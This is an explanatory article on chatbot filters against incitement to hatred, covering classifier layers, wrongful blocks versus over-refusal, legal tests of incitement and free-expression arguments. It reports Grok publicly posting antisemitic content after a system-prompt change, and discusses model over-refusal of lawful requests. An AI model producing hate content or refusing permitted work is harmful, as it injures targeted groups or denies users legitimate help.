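# Filters against incitement to hatred in language models and their cost to freedom of expression

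## How a chatbot's output is restrained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet, that includes hate propaganda as well as histories of propaganda and arguments against it. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, is a product that lets people talk to a language model.

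The companies behind chatbots try to keep them from producing incitement to hatred, which means advocacy of hatred against a group that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Hate speech is broader. It is speech that attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic (a trait such as religion, ethnicity or disability that a law or policy names as grounds for protection), whether or not any law forbids it. The vocabulary of incitement also appears in much lawful writing. Historians quote it, novelists give it to their villains, and people who have received abuse paste it into a chatbot to ask how to report it. A measure that stops incitement will usually stop some of this writing too. How much lawful writing it stops, and whether anyone notices, depends partly on where in the system it operates.

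### The path of a request

A history teacher might ask a chatbot for a short radio speech against a religious minority, in the style of 1930s propaganda, for pupils to analyse in class. The purpose is legitimate, but the speech could be used as actual propaganda outside the lesson.

The company places a system prompt before the teacher's words, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language on how the chatbot should behave. Users seldom see all of it. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its Claude models, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in September 2026 that the company had left out other blocks, which vary with the features in use.

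A filter may check the request before the model starts to write. The filter is a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it scores a text and can block it. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses only the user's request, which it labels safe or unsafe. It also identifies the relevant part of the content policy, which is the company's written rules on what users may ask for and what the model may produce. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers on the company's cloud service that check both the request and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find at one of four severity levels. If the teacher's request reaches a level at which the filter acts, the application gets an error code instead of a reply.

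If the request passes, the model's training influences whether it writes the speech, writes a milder version with commentary, or declines in a sentence or two.

A filter on the reply has more information than a filter on the request, because the same request can produce either an annotated extract or a polished piece of agitation. But chatbots often display a reply as they produce it. In Microsoft's system, the text appears until the filter detects a problem, so a teacher who asked for a speech may receive only half of it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, once a filter has cut off a reply, the developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation, because continuing without doing so leads to more refusals.

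Filters can steer or interrupt a reply as well as block it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when one of Anthropic's classifiers fires, the company can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. It stops Claude from responding entirely only in a narrow set of cases. The voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live* have checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt the reply or play a spoken safety message. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note in the accompanying data. Microsoft could have chosen to block requests during an outage instead.

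### Where restraint can enter

Much of a chatbot's reply is determined well before the request arrives. A developer can leave hateful text out of the training data or balance it with other material. In later training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, it can reward replies that follow the policy. After that, it can add a system prompt and filters, and finally set rules about accounts. Developers commonly combine several of these measures. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes training to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking after release.

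A system prompt is only text, so companies can change it much faster than they can retrain a model, and they use it for repairs. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely dealt with the problem by updating its chatbot's system prompt, and left correcting it through training to future releases.

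Instructions that are easy to change can also quickly cause accidents. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories on the social network X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to a weekend update of the system prompt, which told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" so long as they were well substantiated. According to Hadas Gold's CNN report *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, the company blamed other instructions, active for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread when it should have declined. On either account, a few lines of text sometimes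 overrode whatever restraint training had put in place.

Account rules apply to people rather than to particular texts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its products to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", and if the company suspects a breach, it may warn the user or go as far as closing the account. Anthropic adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This matters because a filter's mistake could otherwise be recorded as the user's misconduct. Account-level measures can also detect activity that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations, which Anthropic looks for by summarizing individual interactions and searching the summaries.

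### Two kinds of error

Any of these measures can block acceptable content or let through content it should block. These errors have different names depending on whether a filter or the model makes them.

| | Let through | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable request or reply | Correct | By a filter: wrongful block. By the model: over-refusal |
| Inciting request or reply | By a filter: miss. By the model: harmful compliance | Correct |

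A wrongful block, or false positive, occurs when a filter stops an acceptable request or reply. A miss, or false negative, occurs when a filter lets an inciting one through. Over-refusal occurs when the model itself declines a request it should have met, and harmful compliance occurs when it produces forbidden content on request.

The law and a company's policy may set different standards for acceptable output. If the policy forbids more than the law does, a filter that applies it perfectly will still block lawful speech. An error rate measured against the policy does not count the blocking of that speech as an error, so a low rate is weak evidence that the filter does little harm to freedom of expression.

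Adding layers lets less inciting text through but blocks more acceptable requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a request filter, a model and a reply filter each wrongly stop 1 in 100 acceptable cases and wrongly pass 1 in 10 inciting ones, and that their errors are independent. Inciting text then reaches the user only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. An acceptable request succeeds only if none of the three stops it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97. The three layers together therefore block about 3 in 100 acceptable requests, compared with 1 in 100 for a single layer.

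In practice, the layers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because all the layers tend to misclassify ambiguous texts. If all three always erred on the same texts, two of them would add nothing, so 1 in 10 inciting requests would still get through and 1 in 100 acceptable ones would still be blocked.

### A block and a refusal

A wrongful block and an over-refusal may look much the same to the teacher, who gets no speech either way, but for the company they are faults in separate pieces of software. Anthropic distinguishes them for developers by format. A stop by a classifier comes with a machine-readable marker and the policy category behind it, while a refusal by the model is ordinary text. (Inputs that fail a validation check produce an error code instead.) Confusingly, the classifier's marker is the word "refusal". Researchers mix the terms too. *Safe responses matter* (2026), for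 example, uses "over-refusal" for the mistakes of filters on requests.

Blocks are easier to count than refusals. A developer can count blocks by their marker, but counting refusals requires a person or another classifier to judge what the model wrote. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard, a moderation tool that detects refusals as a separate task from detecting malicious intent in requests and safety risks in replies.

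Wrongful blocks and over-refusal also have different remedies. A company can reduce wrongful blocks without changing the model, by retraining the filter or raising its threshold, the score above which it blocks. Reducing over-refusal requires changing the model's training or its instructions. The filter and the model are separate in Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added, as the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The statement was about the filter's handling of cybersecurity, not hatred, and the company reported its evaluations of the model separately.

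OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports tests on conversations that the company chose for their difficulty. The main measure is whether the model avoided producing anything that OpenAI's policy disallows. For hate, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 0.982 and 0.965, where 1 is perfect. The gap between them may mean very little, since one and two failures in 57 conversations would give those scores. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic.

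The larger limitation is that the measure covers only harmful compliance, so a model that declined every request would score 1. Readers therefore also need a figure for over-refusal, and companies now report on both. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as keeping a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

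### Generating and publishing

Chatbot filters differ from the moderation of hateful posts that social networks have done for years. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language models and harmful content, defines content moderation as the systematic review and filtering of user-generated content to enforce a platform's rules. A moderator in that sense deals with a post that somebody has already written and, usually, shown to others. The teacher's radio speech does not exist yet. One person has asked for it, and nobody else will see it unless that person or an automated agent (a model that can take actions such as posting online) publishes it.

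A chatbot's reply at first appears only on one user's screen. This weakens the case for restraint in one way, because incitement requires an audience. But the user may be that audience, if the chatbot feeds a hatred the user already had. Checking the text as the chatbot writes it can also prevent copies that no one could later withdraw.

A chatbot's mistaken refusal also has different effects from a social network's mistaken removal of a post. A person whose post is removed still has the words and can publish them elsewhere. If a chatbot refuses to write a speech for a teacher, the teacher can still write it unaided, so the refusal withholds help more than it silences. But it may also withhold information that the teacher had no other easy way to get.

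In its *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, contrasts search engines, which retrieve existing information, with chatbots, which generate new content. It also warns of information reaching an "audience of one", tailored to each user in isolation, at the expense of a shared public space. On this view, the privacy of the exchange has a drawback as well as benefits, because nobody else is there to object if a reply is slanted or leaves something out.

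Grok's replies on X were an exception because they became public the moment the chatbot produced them. xAI responded by again separating producing a reply from publishing it. It froze Grok's public account while users could still talk to the chatbot in private, as Gold reported, and announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025).

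### Three layers

The Council of Europe considers that chatbot filters "can amount to content moderation" even when their output is not published. Its *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), in the version sent to member states in March 2026, divides the making of a chatbot into three layers, and freedom of expression can be harmed at each of them.

At the foundation layer, developers train the base model on its initial data. Any restriction at this stage comes from what the data lacks, not from refusals. English dominates the data, for instance, so speakers of less common languages get poorer access to information. At the tool layer, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They align its output with human preferences and apply content policies and filters, so most blocks and refusals originate here. At the product layer, companies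 turn the assistant into an application, which may remember past conversations, draw on a set of trusted documents, or act as an agent. These companies can add their own limits, so a teacher using a school's homework app may face restrictions that the model's developer did not choose.

The layers are less distinct in practice than in the scheme. The Council of Europe places filters in the tool layer, but Microsoft lets customers set the severity at which its filters act, so the builder of the final product helps decide what is filtered. System prompts similarly span both layers.

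The Council of Europe warns that disproportionate filters risk becoming undue influence or, at worst, censorship, and that neglected moderation can help hate speech spread. It says moderation is most likely to harm expression, such as art, parody and satire, when it is automatic, lacks human oversight and ignores context. An imitation of propaganda for a history class seems closely comparable to these examples.

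It also finds that the product layer is the hardest for outsiders to observe, and sees a considerable gap in how undue restrictions there are monitored. The teacher's case suggests why. If the homework app returns only an apology, that message may not show whether the model declined, a filter stopped the reply, or the school's supplier had ruled out the subject in its instructions.

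## What counts as incitement to hatred

Whether a filter is wrong to block the history teacher's radio speech depends on what counts as incitement. Lawyers have worked out the most careful answers, but they disagree with one another. They wrote their tests for people who publish, so the tests need some adjustment before they fit a program that writes on request.

### Two articles of one treaty

The main international text is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and spread information and ideas, so it covers readers as well as speakers. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

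Article 20(2) obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" when it constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The article covers only speech that meets both conditions. A text that expresses contempt for a religious group but urges nobody to do anything may be advocacy of hatred without being incitement. A call to beat up supporters of a rival football club is incitement to violence, but the article doesn't cover it because the hatred is not national, racial or religious.

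The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, said in its general comment 34 that every ban under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19(3). Article 20 adds only that the state must legislate against this one kind of speech.

The committee reads Article 19(3) strictly. A law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and the restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work. The state must also show a direct and immediate connection between the particular expression and the threat. For example, the committee accepted that Canada could move to a non-teaching post a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious community, to protect children of that faith. It rejected a ban on advertising in one language that was meant to protect another, because the authorities could have protected that language without restricting expression.

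Neither article binds companies directly, although researchers use both as a yardstick for company policies.

### The Rabat Plan of Action

The treaty does not define hatred, advocacy or incitement. In 2011 and 2012 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, brought together about 45 experts to work out how states should apply Article 20. They adopted their conclusions in Rabat, Morocco, as the Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013).

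The plan separates three tiers of expression:

1. expression that constitutes a criminal offence;
2. expression that is not criminal but may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions;
3. expression that justifies no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance, civility and respect for others.

The plan refers states to the definitions in the Camden Principles, which the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 drew up. Under these definitions, hatred means intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. Incitement means statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members.

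The plan then proposes six factors for deciding whether expression belongs in the criminal tier:

- Context: the social and political situation when the speaker made and spread the statement.
- Speaker: the person's or organisation's standing with the audience.
- Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely passing material on.
- Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech is, its style, and the kind of argument it uses.
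- Extent: how public the speech is, how many people it reaches, how often, by what means, and whether the audience could act on it.
- Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting actual action against the group. The action itself need not happen.

According to *Threshold test* (2022) and United Nations guidance for its field staff, a statement has to meet all six parts of the test to amount to a crime. This requirement is easier to apply to intent and likelihood, which have a minimum that a court can find met or not met, than to context and speaker. Every statement has a context and a speaker, so these are closer to considerations that make a case more or less serious.

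According to the same United Nations guidance, Article 19 still allows states to limit some hate speech that falls below this threshold, provided that the limit has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect.

### Hate speech, offence, toxicity and dangerous speech

Incitement covers a small part of hate speech. A slur shouted at a stranger attacks that person for a protected characteristic, but it doesn't necessarily urge anyone else to act. Offensive speech is a broader category still, and depends on the listener's reaction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects even deeply offensive expression. It also protects believers, but doesn't shield their beliefs from criticism. The UN Human Rights Committee regards blasphemy laws as incompatible with the treaty except where the speech they prohibit meets the conditions of Article 20(2).

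Toxicity is a term from automated moderation, not from law. Developers of moderation tools have typically used it for rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. This is different from incitement to hatred, though the two often occur together. A filter trained to detect toxicity may therefore miss a courteous essay proposing to strip a minority of its rights and flag a furious insult about someone's cooking.

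Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer, introduced the term "dangerous speech" for expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against another group. Her organisation, the Dangerous Speech Project, points out that such speech often works through fear instead of hatred. A common technique is to warn that a minority is about to attack, which makes violence against it look like self-defence. A text that does this may contain no insults. Some texts never mention the target group and instead attack members of the speaker's own group who sympathise with it.

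In The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), Benesch explained that nobody can draw up a list of words that count as dangerous speech. Her method considers the speaker, the audience, the message, its social and historical context, and how it is spread. These resemble the Rabat factors, but they leave out intent. Someone who sincerely believes and repeats a false rumour of an impending massacre may produce dangerous speech without committing incitement. Intent is essential when deciding whether to punish a person, but a chatbot company's decision is closer to judging whether a piece of text could do damage, and Benesch's approach seems more natural for that.

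### American and European law

In the leading American case, Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that there might be revenge if the government continued what he called its suppression of white people. The court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

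Stirring up hatred, however extreme, is not enough to meet that test, and neither is calling for violence at some indefinite time. The United States joined the treaty with a reservation stating that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its constitution protects.

European law sets a lower threshold. The EU's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Inciting hatred can be enough, even without a call to action. States must also punish people who publicly deny, condone or grossly trivialise genocide against such a group, if doing so is likely to incite violence or hatred. That condition matters because the UN Human Rights Committee considers general bans on mistaken opinions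 about history incompatible with the treaty.

The decision allows states to limit punishment to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. States may also protect groups that the decision does not name.

Germany sets two conditions in its Criminal Code's *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018). The speech must be suited to disturbing the public peace, and it must also stir up hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or any other part of the population, call for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attack people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them. The offence used to cover only groups. According to BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, the EU decision required the German legislature to extend it to individuals targeted as members of a group. The penalty is three months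 to five years in prison, according to a summary by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament.

| | US: Brandenburg | EU framework decision | Germany: section 130(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speech must urge or stir up | Lawless action | Violence or hatred | Hatred, or violent or arbitrary measures; attacks on dignity also count |
| Closeness to harm | Imminent and likely | No general requirement; states may require a likely disturbance of public order | Suited to disturbing the public peace |
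| Groups | Any | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | These and other parts of the population |

The German offence may soon change again. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, put forward a bill to add denial of Israel's right to exist to the offence, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). Under a separate government bill, people sentenced to at least a year in prison for the offence could lose the right to stand for election, Rath reported in *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (2026). A developer that trained "illegal incitement" into a model as a fixed category would therefore have to choose which country's law to use, and from what date.

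### Seven test requests

The following invented requests make it possible to compare legal tests and, later, the designs of filters and models.

1. The call to attack: a user wants a leaflet urging people to attack members of a religious minority in their town.
2. The athletes post: a user wants a social media post arguing that transgender women should not compete in women's sport.
3. The immigration speech: a user wants a campaign speech for ending all immigration.
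4. The villain's monologue: a novelist wants a bigoted character to explain his hatred in his own words.
5. The translation: a historian wants an English version of a propaganda pamphlet from the 1930s.
6. The polite rewrite: a forum moderator pastes in an abusive comment about an ethnic group and wants a courteous version.
7. The coded joke: a user wants a joke that refers to a minority only through innocent-looking words that members of a hate movement use as code.

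The table runs each of them through the Rabat factors, taking what users say about themselves as true.

| Request | Context | Speaker | Intent | Content and form | Extent | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack | Worst where violence is recent | Unknown | Clear from the request | Direct call to violence | Local public | Possibly high |
| Athletes post | Current political dispute | Unknown | To persuade | Argument about sporting rules | Public, size unknown | Low |
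| Immigration speech | More sensitive during unrest | Candidate or supporter | To change policy | Argument, unless it vilifies immigrants | Public, perhaps large | Low, rising with vilification |
| Villain's monologue | A novel | Novelist | To portray bigotry | Hateful, inside a story | The book's readers | Low |
| Translation | Historical research | Historian | To study | Hateful and perhaps direct | One reader at first | Low |
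| Polite rewrite | Online forum | Moderator | To calm a discussion | Insults removed, claims perhaps kept | The forum's readers | Usually low |
| Coded joke | Depends on who knows the code | Unknown | Unclear | Innocent on its surface | Unknown | Usually low |

Only the call to attack is likely to reach the criminal tier, and only once somebody distributes the leaflet or tries to. American courts might still protect a leaflet that urged violence in general terms, but they would be much less likely to protect one that told an angry crowd to go to a particular street that night. In Germany, a public call for violence against the minority could be a crime even if it named no time or place.

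The athletes post and the immigration speech are political arguments. Some readers will find them hurtful, which may put them in the third tier. Article 20(2) does not list gender identity. The German phrase about parts of the population could cover transgender people, but arguing for a change to a competition's rules is not by itself incitement to hatred against them. Much depends on what the model writes. A speech about housing and wages could become incitement if the model called immigrants vermin and said citizens should drive them out.

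The novel's monologue and the historian's translation may use words as bad as the leaflet's, but they aren't incitement. The novelist portrays hatred and the historian studies it. Neither is trying to turn an audience against the group, and their work is unlikely to do so. If someone cut the monologue out of the novel and posted it as a manifesto, the same words would be assessed differently.

Removing the insults makes the comment less toxic, but if it demanded that shops refuse to serve the group, a polite version would still advocate discrimination and might persuade more people. A good reply might keep a legitimate complaint and drop the demand. The coded joke does not look hateful to a reader who does not know the code, and it is unlikely to be incitement under the Rabat test. In Germany, however, a public joke of this kind might qualify as an attack on human dignity if it maligned the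 group badly enough.

### What a model cannot observe

A court considers the six factors after the event, with witnesses and evidence, whereas a chatbot has to respond beforehand, usually with only the conversation and the company's instructions.

A language model can examine a text's content and form directly. It has some information about context, such as the history of hatred against a particular group, but may have none about an arson attack on a place of worship in the user's town yesterday. A search tool would help with recent events, but not with those that happen between the writing of the text and its publication. The Rabat test covers the situation at both times.

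A chatbot mostly cannot observe the speaker, the intent or the reach. It normally cannot check a user's claim to be a historian, but the claim can still be informative. Suppose that 5 in 100 people who ask for such a translation want to spread the propaganda, and that 60% of the others mention research. If people with bad intentions mention research just as often, the chance of misuse remains 5% among those who mention it. If only 20% of them do, then 1 of the 5 and 57 of the other 95 will mention it, so the chance falls to 1 in 58, or below 2%. The value of a stated purpose therefore depends on how often people lie about it, and they would probably lie more often if doing so reliably got them a reply.

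The model has some indirect evidence. An operator's system prompt might establish that the chatbot serves a university archive. A request for a leaflet or a post gives a clue about reach, since both are meant for other readers. Likelihood of harm is harder to judge because it depends on most of the other factors, including those the model cannot see.

A filter that checks only the finished text has even less information. If a historian and an agitator receive the same translation, the filter must give both copies the same score, so it either blocks the historian or lets the agitator through. A better filter can make fewer errors about what a text means, but telling these two users apart requires information from outside the text.

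### Does reach matter less for a chatbot?

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argue in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) that the Rabat factors favour looser limits on chatbots than on social networks. They reason that dissemination and harm are more remote with a chatbot, because it generally shows hateful content only to someone who asked for it, whereas a social network also shows it to people who did not. They conclude that most limits on hate speech, if needed at all, belong in the systems that publish text rather than in those that generate it.

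This argument is persuasive for several of the test requests. The historian's translation has one reader, who already has the original, so blocking it protects almost nobody. If the historian later posts it as new propaganda, a social network can judge the post with more context.

The argument depends on the explicit assumption that developers' training works well enough for only those who request such content to receive it. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 contradicted both parts of this assumption. The chatbot published its replies to everyone on X, and by xAI's account it echoed extremist posts when it should have declined. The argument therefore applies best to private conversations with a chatbot that behaves as intended, and hardly at all to one that posts by itself.

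Even a private request can be a step towards publication. If the leaflet's author prints it or posts it on a site without moderation, a social network's moderators will never see it, so the chatbot may be the only checkpoint. According to the Deutscher Bundestag summary, which gives the 2009 wording, German law covers people who produce inciting writings as well as those who distribute them, although production is an offence only if the producer intends the writings to be used. Quantity also matters under the Rabat test, where extent includes how much someone communicates and how often. A chatbot can write a thousand variants of a message for one user, each of which then looks like a separate post.

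Speech to a small audience is also not always safe. juraexamen.info's *OLG Hamm* describes how German courts convicted two football fans under the part of section 130 that deals with Nazi genocide. They had sung a song outside a stadium, near a group of opposing supporters, and only bystanders heard them. The Dangerous Speech Project gives more weight to whether an audience is already fearful, and whether it relies on one source of information, than to its size alone. Someone who asks a chatbot for hateful text about a minority may already be largely persuaded, which reduces the harm of the reply, or may be unusually ready to act, which increases it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama studied company policies and the responses to 28 prompts per chatbot, not what users did with the text afterwards, so their work cannot show which effect is larger.

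The limited reach of a model's reply still seems a good reason for latitude, unless the request points to a wider audience, as a request for a leaflet does. Models already appear to make this distinction to some extent. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models and found that all except DeepSeek's were more likely to provide abstract arguments than content for social media. They suggest that the models may be more sensitive to requests for advocacy. A user can easily get around this distinction, though, by asking for the arguments and pasting them into a post.

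## The arguments for latitude and for restraint

If a model refuses to write a campaigner's speech on immigration, the campaigner may have lost some freedom of expression, or only a writing aid. The company that runs the model may have exercised its own freedom of expression by refusing. How good a reason the company needs therefore depends partly on whose expression the speech would have been.

### Whose expression is a reply?

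A language model's reply could count as the expression of the user, the company or the model, or as nobody's expression. Even if it is nobody's, the reader may have a right to receive it.

Most of the legal debate is about the US First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It doesn't require a company to let its chatbot write anything. But to decide what the amendment protects, lawyers have had to work out what is valuable in a chatbot's reply, and that also matters for judging companies.

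Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. One of their three grounds is that the company shapes replies by choosing training data and rewarding some answers over others, a little as a publisher shapes a newspaper by hiring reporters. They admit that this ground is shaky, because the company can't foresee most of what the model will write. Another ground is that users have a right to speak, and a model is a tool for speaking, as a camera is for someone who films the police and publishes the recording.

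Some proponents of latitude consider the reader's right to receive ideas their strongest argument. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the US Supreme Court relied on the rights of Americans who received foreign propaganda by post, not on those of the foreign government that sent it. Americans likewise have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no constitutional rights. On this view, a language model's reply can deserve protection even if it has no speaker.

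*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting model output, but objects that speech also requires an intention to communicate, so the crash of a falling tree does not become speech because someone hears it. The comparison seems weak because a model's reply, unlike the crash, often contains an argument that a listener could accept or reject.

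In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model writes. The company built the model to produce almost any message, including many the company would reject, so a reply is no more the company's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. Nor is it the user's speech, because users ask for something they have not already thought of. Salib accepts some protection for listening and for tools that help people speak, but this protection is weaker, so a government could restrict output without passing the strictest constitutional tests.

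His account fits some requests better than others. A user who asks a chatbot what to think about immigration receives something like another person's answer, while one who supplies six points and asks for a speech receives their own argument in better prose. The historian's translation conveys the pamphlet author's message, which neither the historian nor the company endorses.

The disagreement would matter in court if a government restricted hateful output. *Unsettled Law* (2024) gives the example of a law that prevents models from disparaging ethnic groups. Such a law could be unconstitutional if models' replies are speech, but the government would have wide latitude if they are not. Salib is less certain that the government would have that latitude. American law does not let the state single out racist threats for the view they express, and he thinks courts might object to a similar rule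 for chatbots. He suggests that cautious regulators forbid threats of all kinds, including racist ones.

First Amendment protection would not make every reply lawful either. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, points out that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply to AI output. The Brandenburg exception for incitement presumably applies too.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes the judge as "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, called her analysis cursory. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, which left the question open. OpenAI faces a similar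 dispute in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Few people claim that the model itself has a right to free expression. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) summarizes a popular view among philosophers that models are not conscious, can't reflectively endorse what they write, and have no interests that such a right could protect. Brown also discusses the philosopher Sarah Fisher's argument that users control too little of a model's wording to be its sole authors, but can make the text their own by adopting it, for instance by pasting it into a post. A filter acts before the user can adopt the text, so the reader's right to receive the reply and the user's interest in having a tool support the case against blocking better than the idea that the words are already the user's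 own.

### The Council of Europe's criteria

In Europe the question arises under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas, including ideas that offend, shock or disturb. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI. The Council of Europe suggests four criteria for deciding whether expression made with AI deserves the same protection, and the same limits, as human expression:

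1. whether a person directed the generation, or whether it was partly or fully automated, for example by an agent;
2. the design choices at each layer of the system, the reasons for them, and their effect on freedom of expression;
3. the substance of the human expression that the output conveys, given that it draws on the user's request and on earlier human writing;
4. how far the output reflects, transforms or departs from what the user intended.

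The forum moderator's polite rewrite shows why one criterion is not enough. The moderator directed the work, and the result may closely match what they intended, but the substance comes from whoever wrote the abusive comment. The immigration speech does well on the first and fourth criteria if the user supplied the arguments, and less well if the user typed one line and accepted whatever the model produced. An agent that writes and posts messages all night under a general instruction to promote a campaign does badly on the first criterion.

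The criteria have no weights, so two careful people could apply them to the same reply and disagree. But they avoid the all-or-nothing choice found in much of the American debate, which seems sensible because the requests differ so much.

### The case for latitude

The argument that chatbots should meet lawful requests, even distasteful ones, has four premises:

1. People form and express opinions through chatbots.
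2. Refusing a lawful request makes this harder for them.
3. A few companies answer for very many people, so their refusals add up.
4. A reply that only one person sees does little harm until somebody publishes it.

The Council of Europe supports the claim about forming and expressing opinions. It expects chatbots to help people with disabilities, people who struggle with language or style, and parodists. But political use is a small part of the total. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Still, 5.75% of a million conversations is 57,500, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week.

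A more serious objection is that help from a model makes expression more uniform. The Council of Europe describes experiments in which people who used AI produced better ideas individually, but the diversity of ideas across the group fell, in one case by 41%. If thousands of campaigners use the same model, more people may take part in the debate while the range of what they say shrinks. This is a reason to rely less on chatbots, but refusing to help some campaigners would not make the others' speeches more varied.

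### Refusal and the company's own freedom

A refusal withholds help without silencing anyone, so Brown treats the right at stake as the user's right to receive information. But people have traditionally held free-speech rights against governments, not companies.

Some philosophers argue that companies must also respect these rights. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer's argument that a company controlling a public forum, such as a large social network, has a moral duty to respect freedom of expression there. This argument is hard to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, where no other speakers are present. A right to information might also support more regulation. It could justify requiring chatbots to answer questions on controversial subjects, but also prohibiting them from spreading conspiracy theories.

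The company can reply that it has its own freedom of expression. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that social networks make expressive choices when they apply their content rules to users' posts. A chatbot company that declines to write the athletes post could claim the same freedom. In August 2026, a federal district court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected, but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). Brown doubts that every restriction expresses something, since users may not see any message in a rule that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual.

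This freedom limits what a state can force a company to do, but it does not show that a particular refusal is a good decision, just as a newspaper's right to reject an article doesn't show that the editor chose well. Calvet-Bademunt (2024) argues for latitude in *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*. He accepts that human rights standards do not bind companies and that the law may protect their choices, but asks companies with great influence over public debate to follow the standards anyway.

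### Free choice among models

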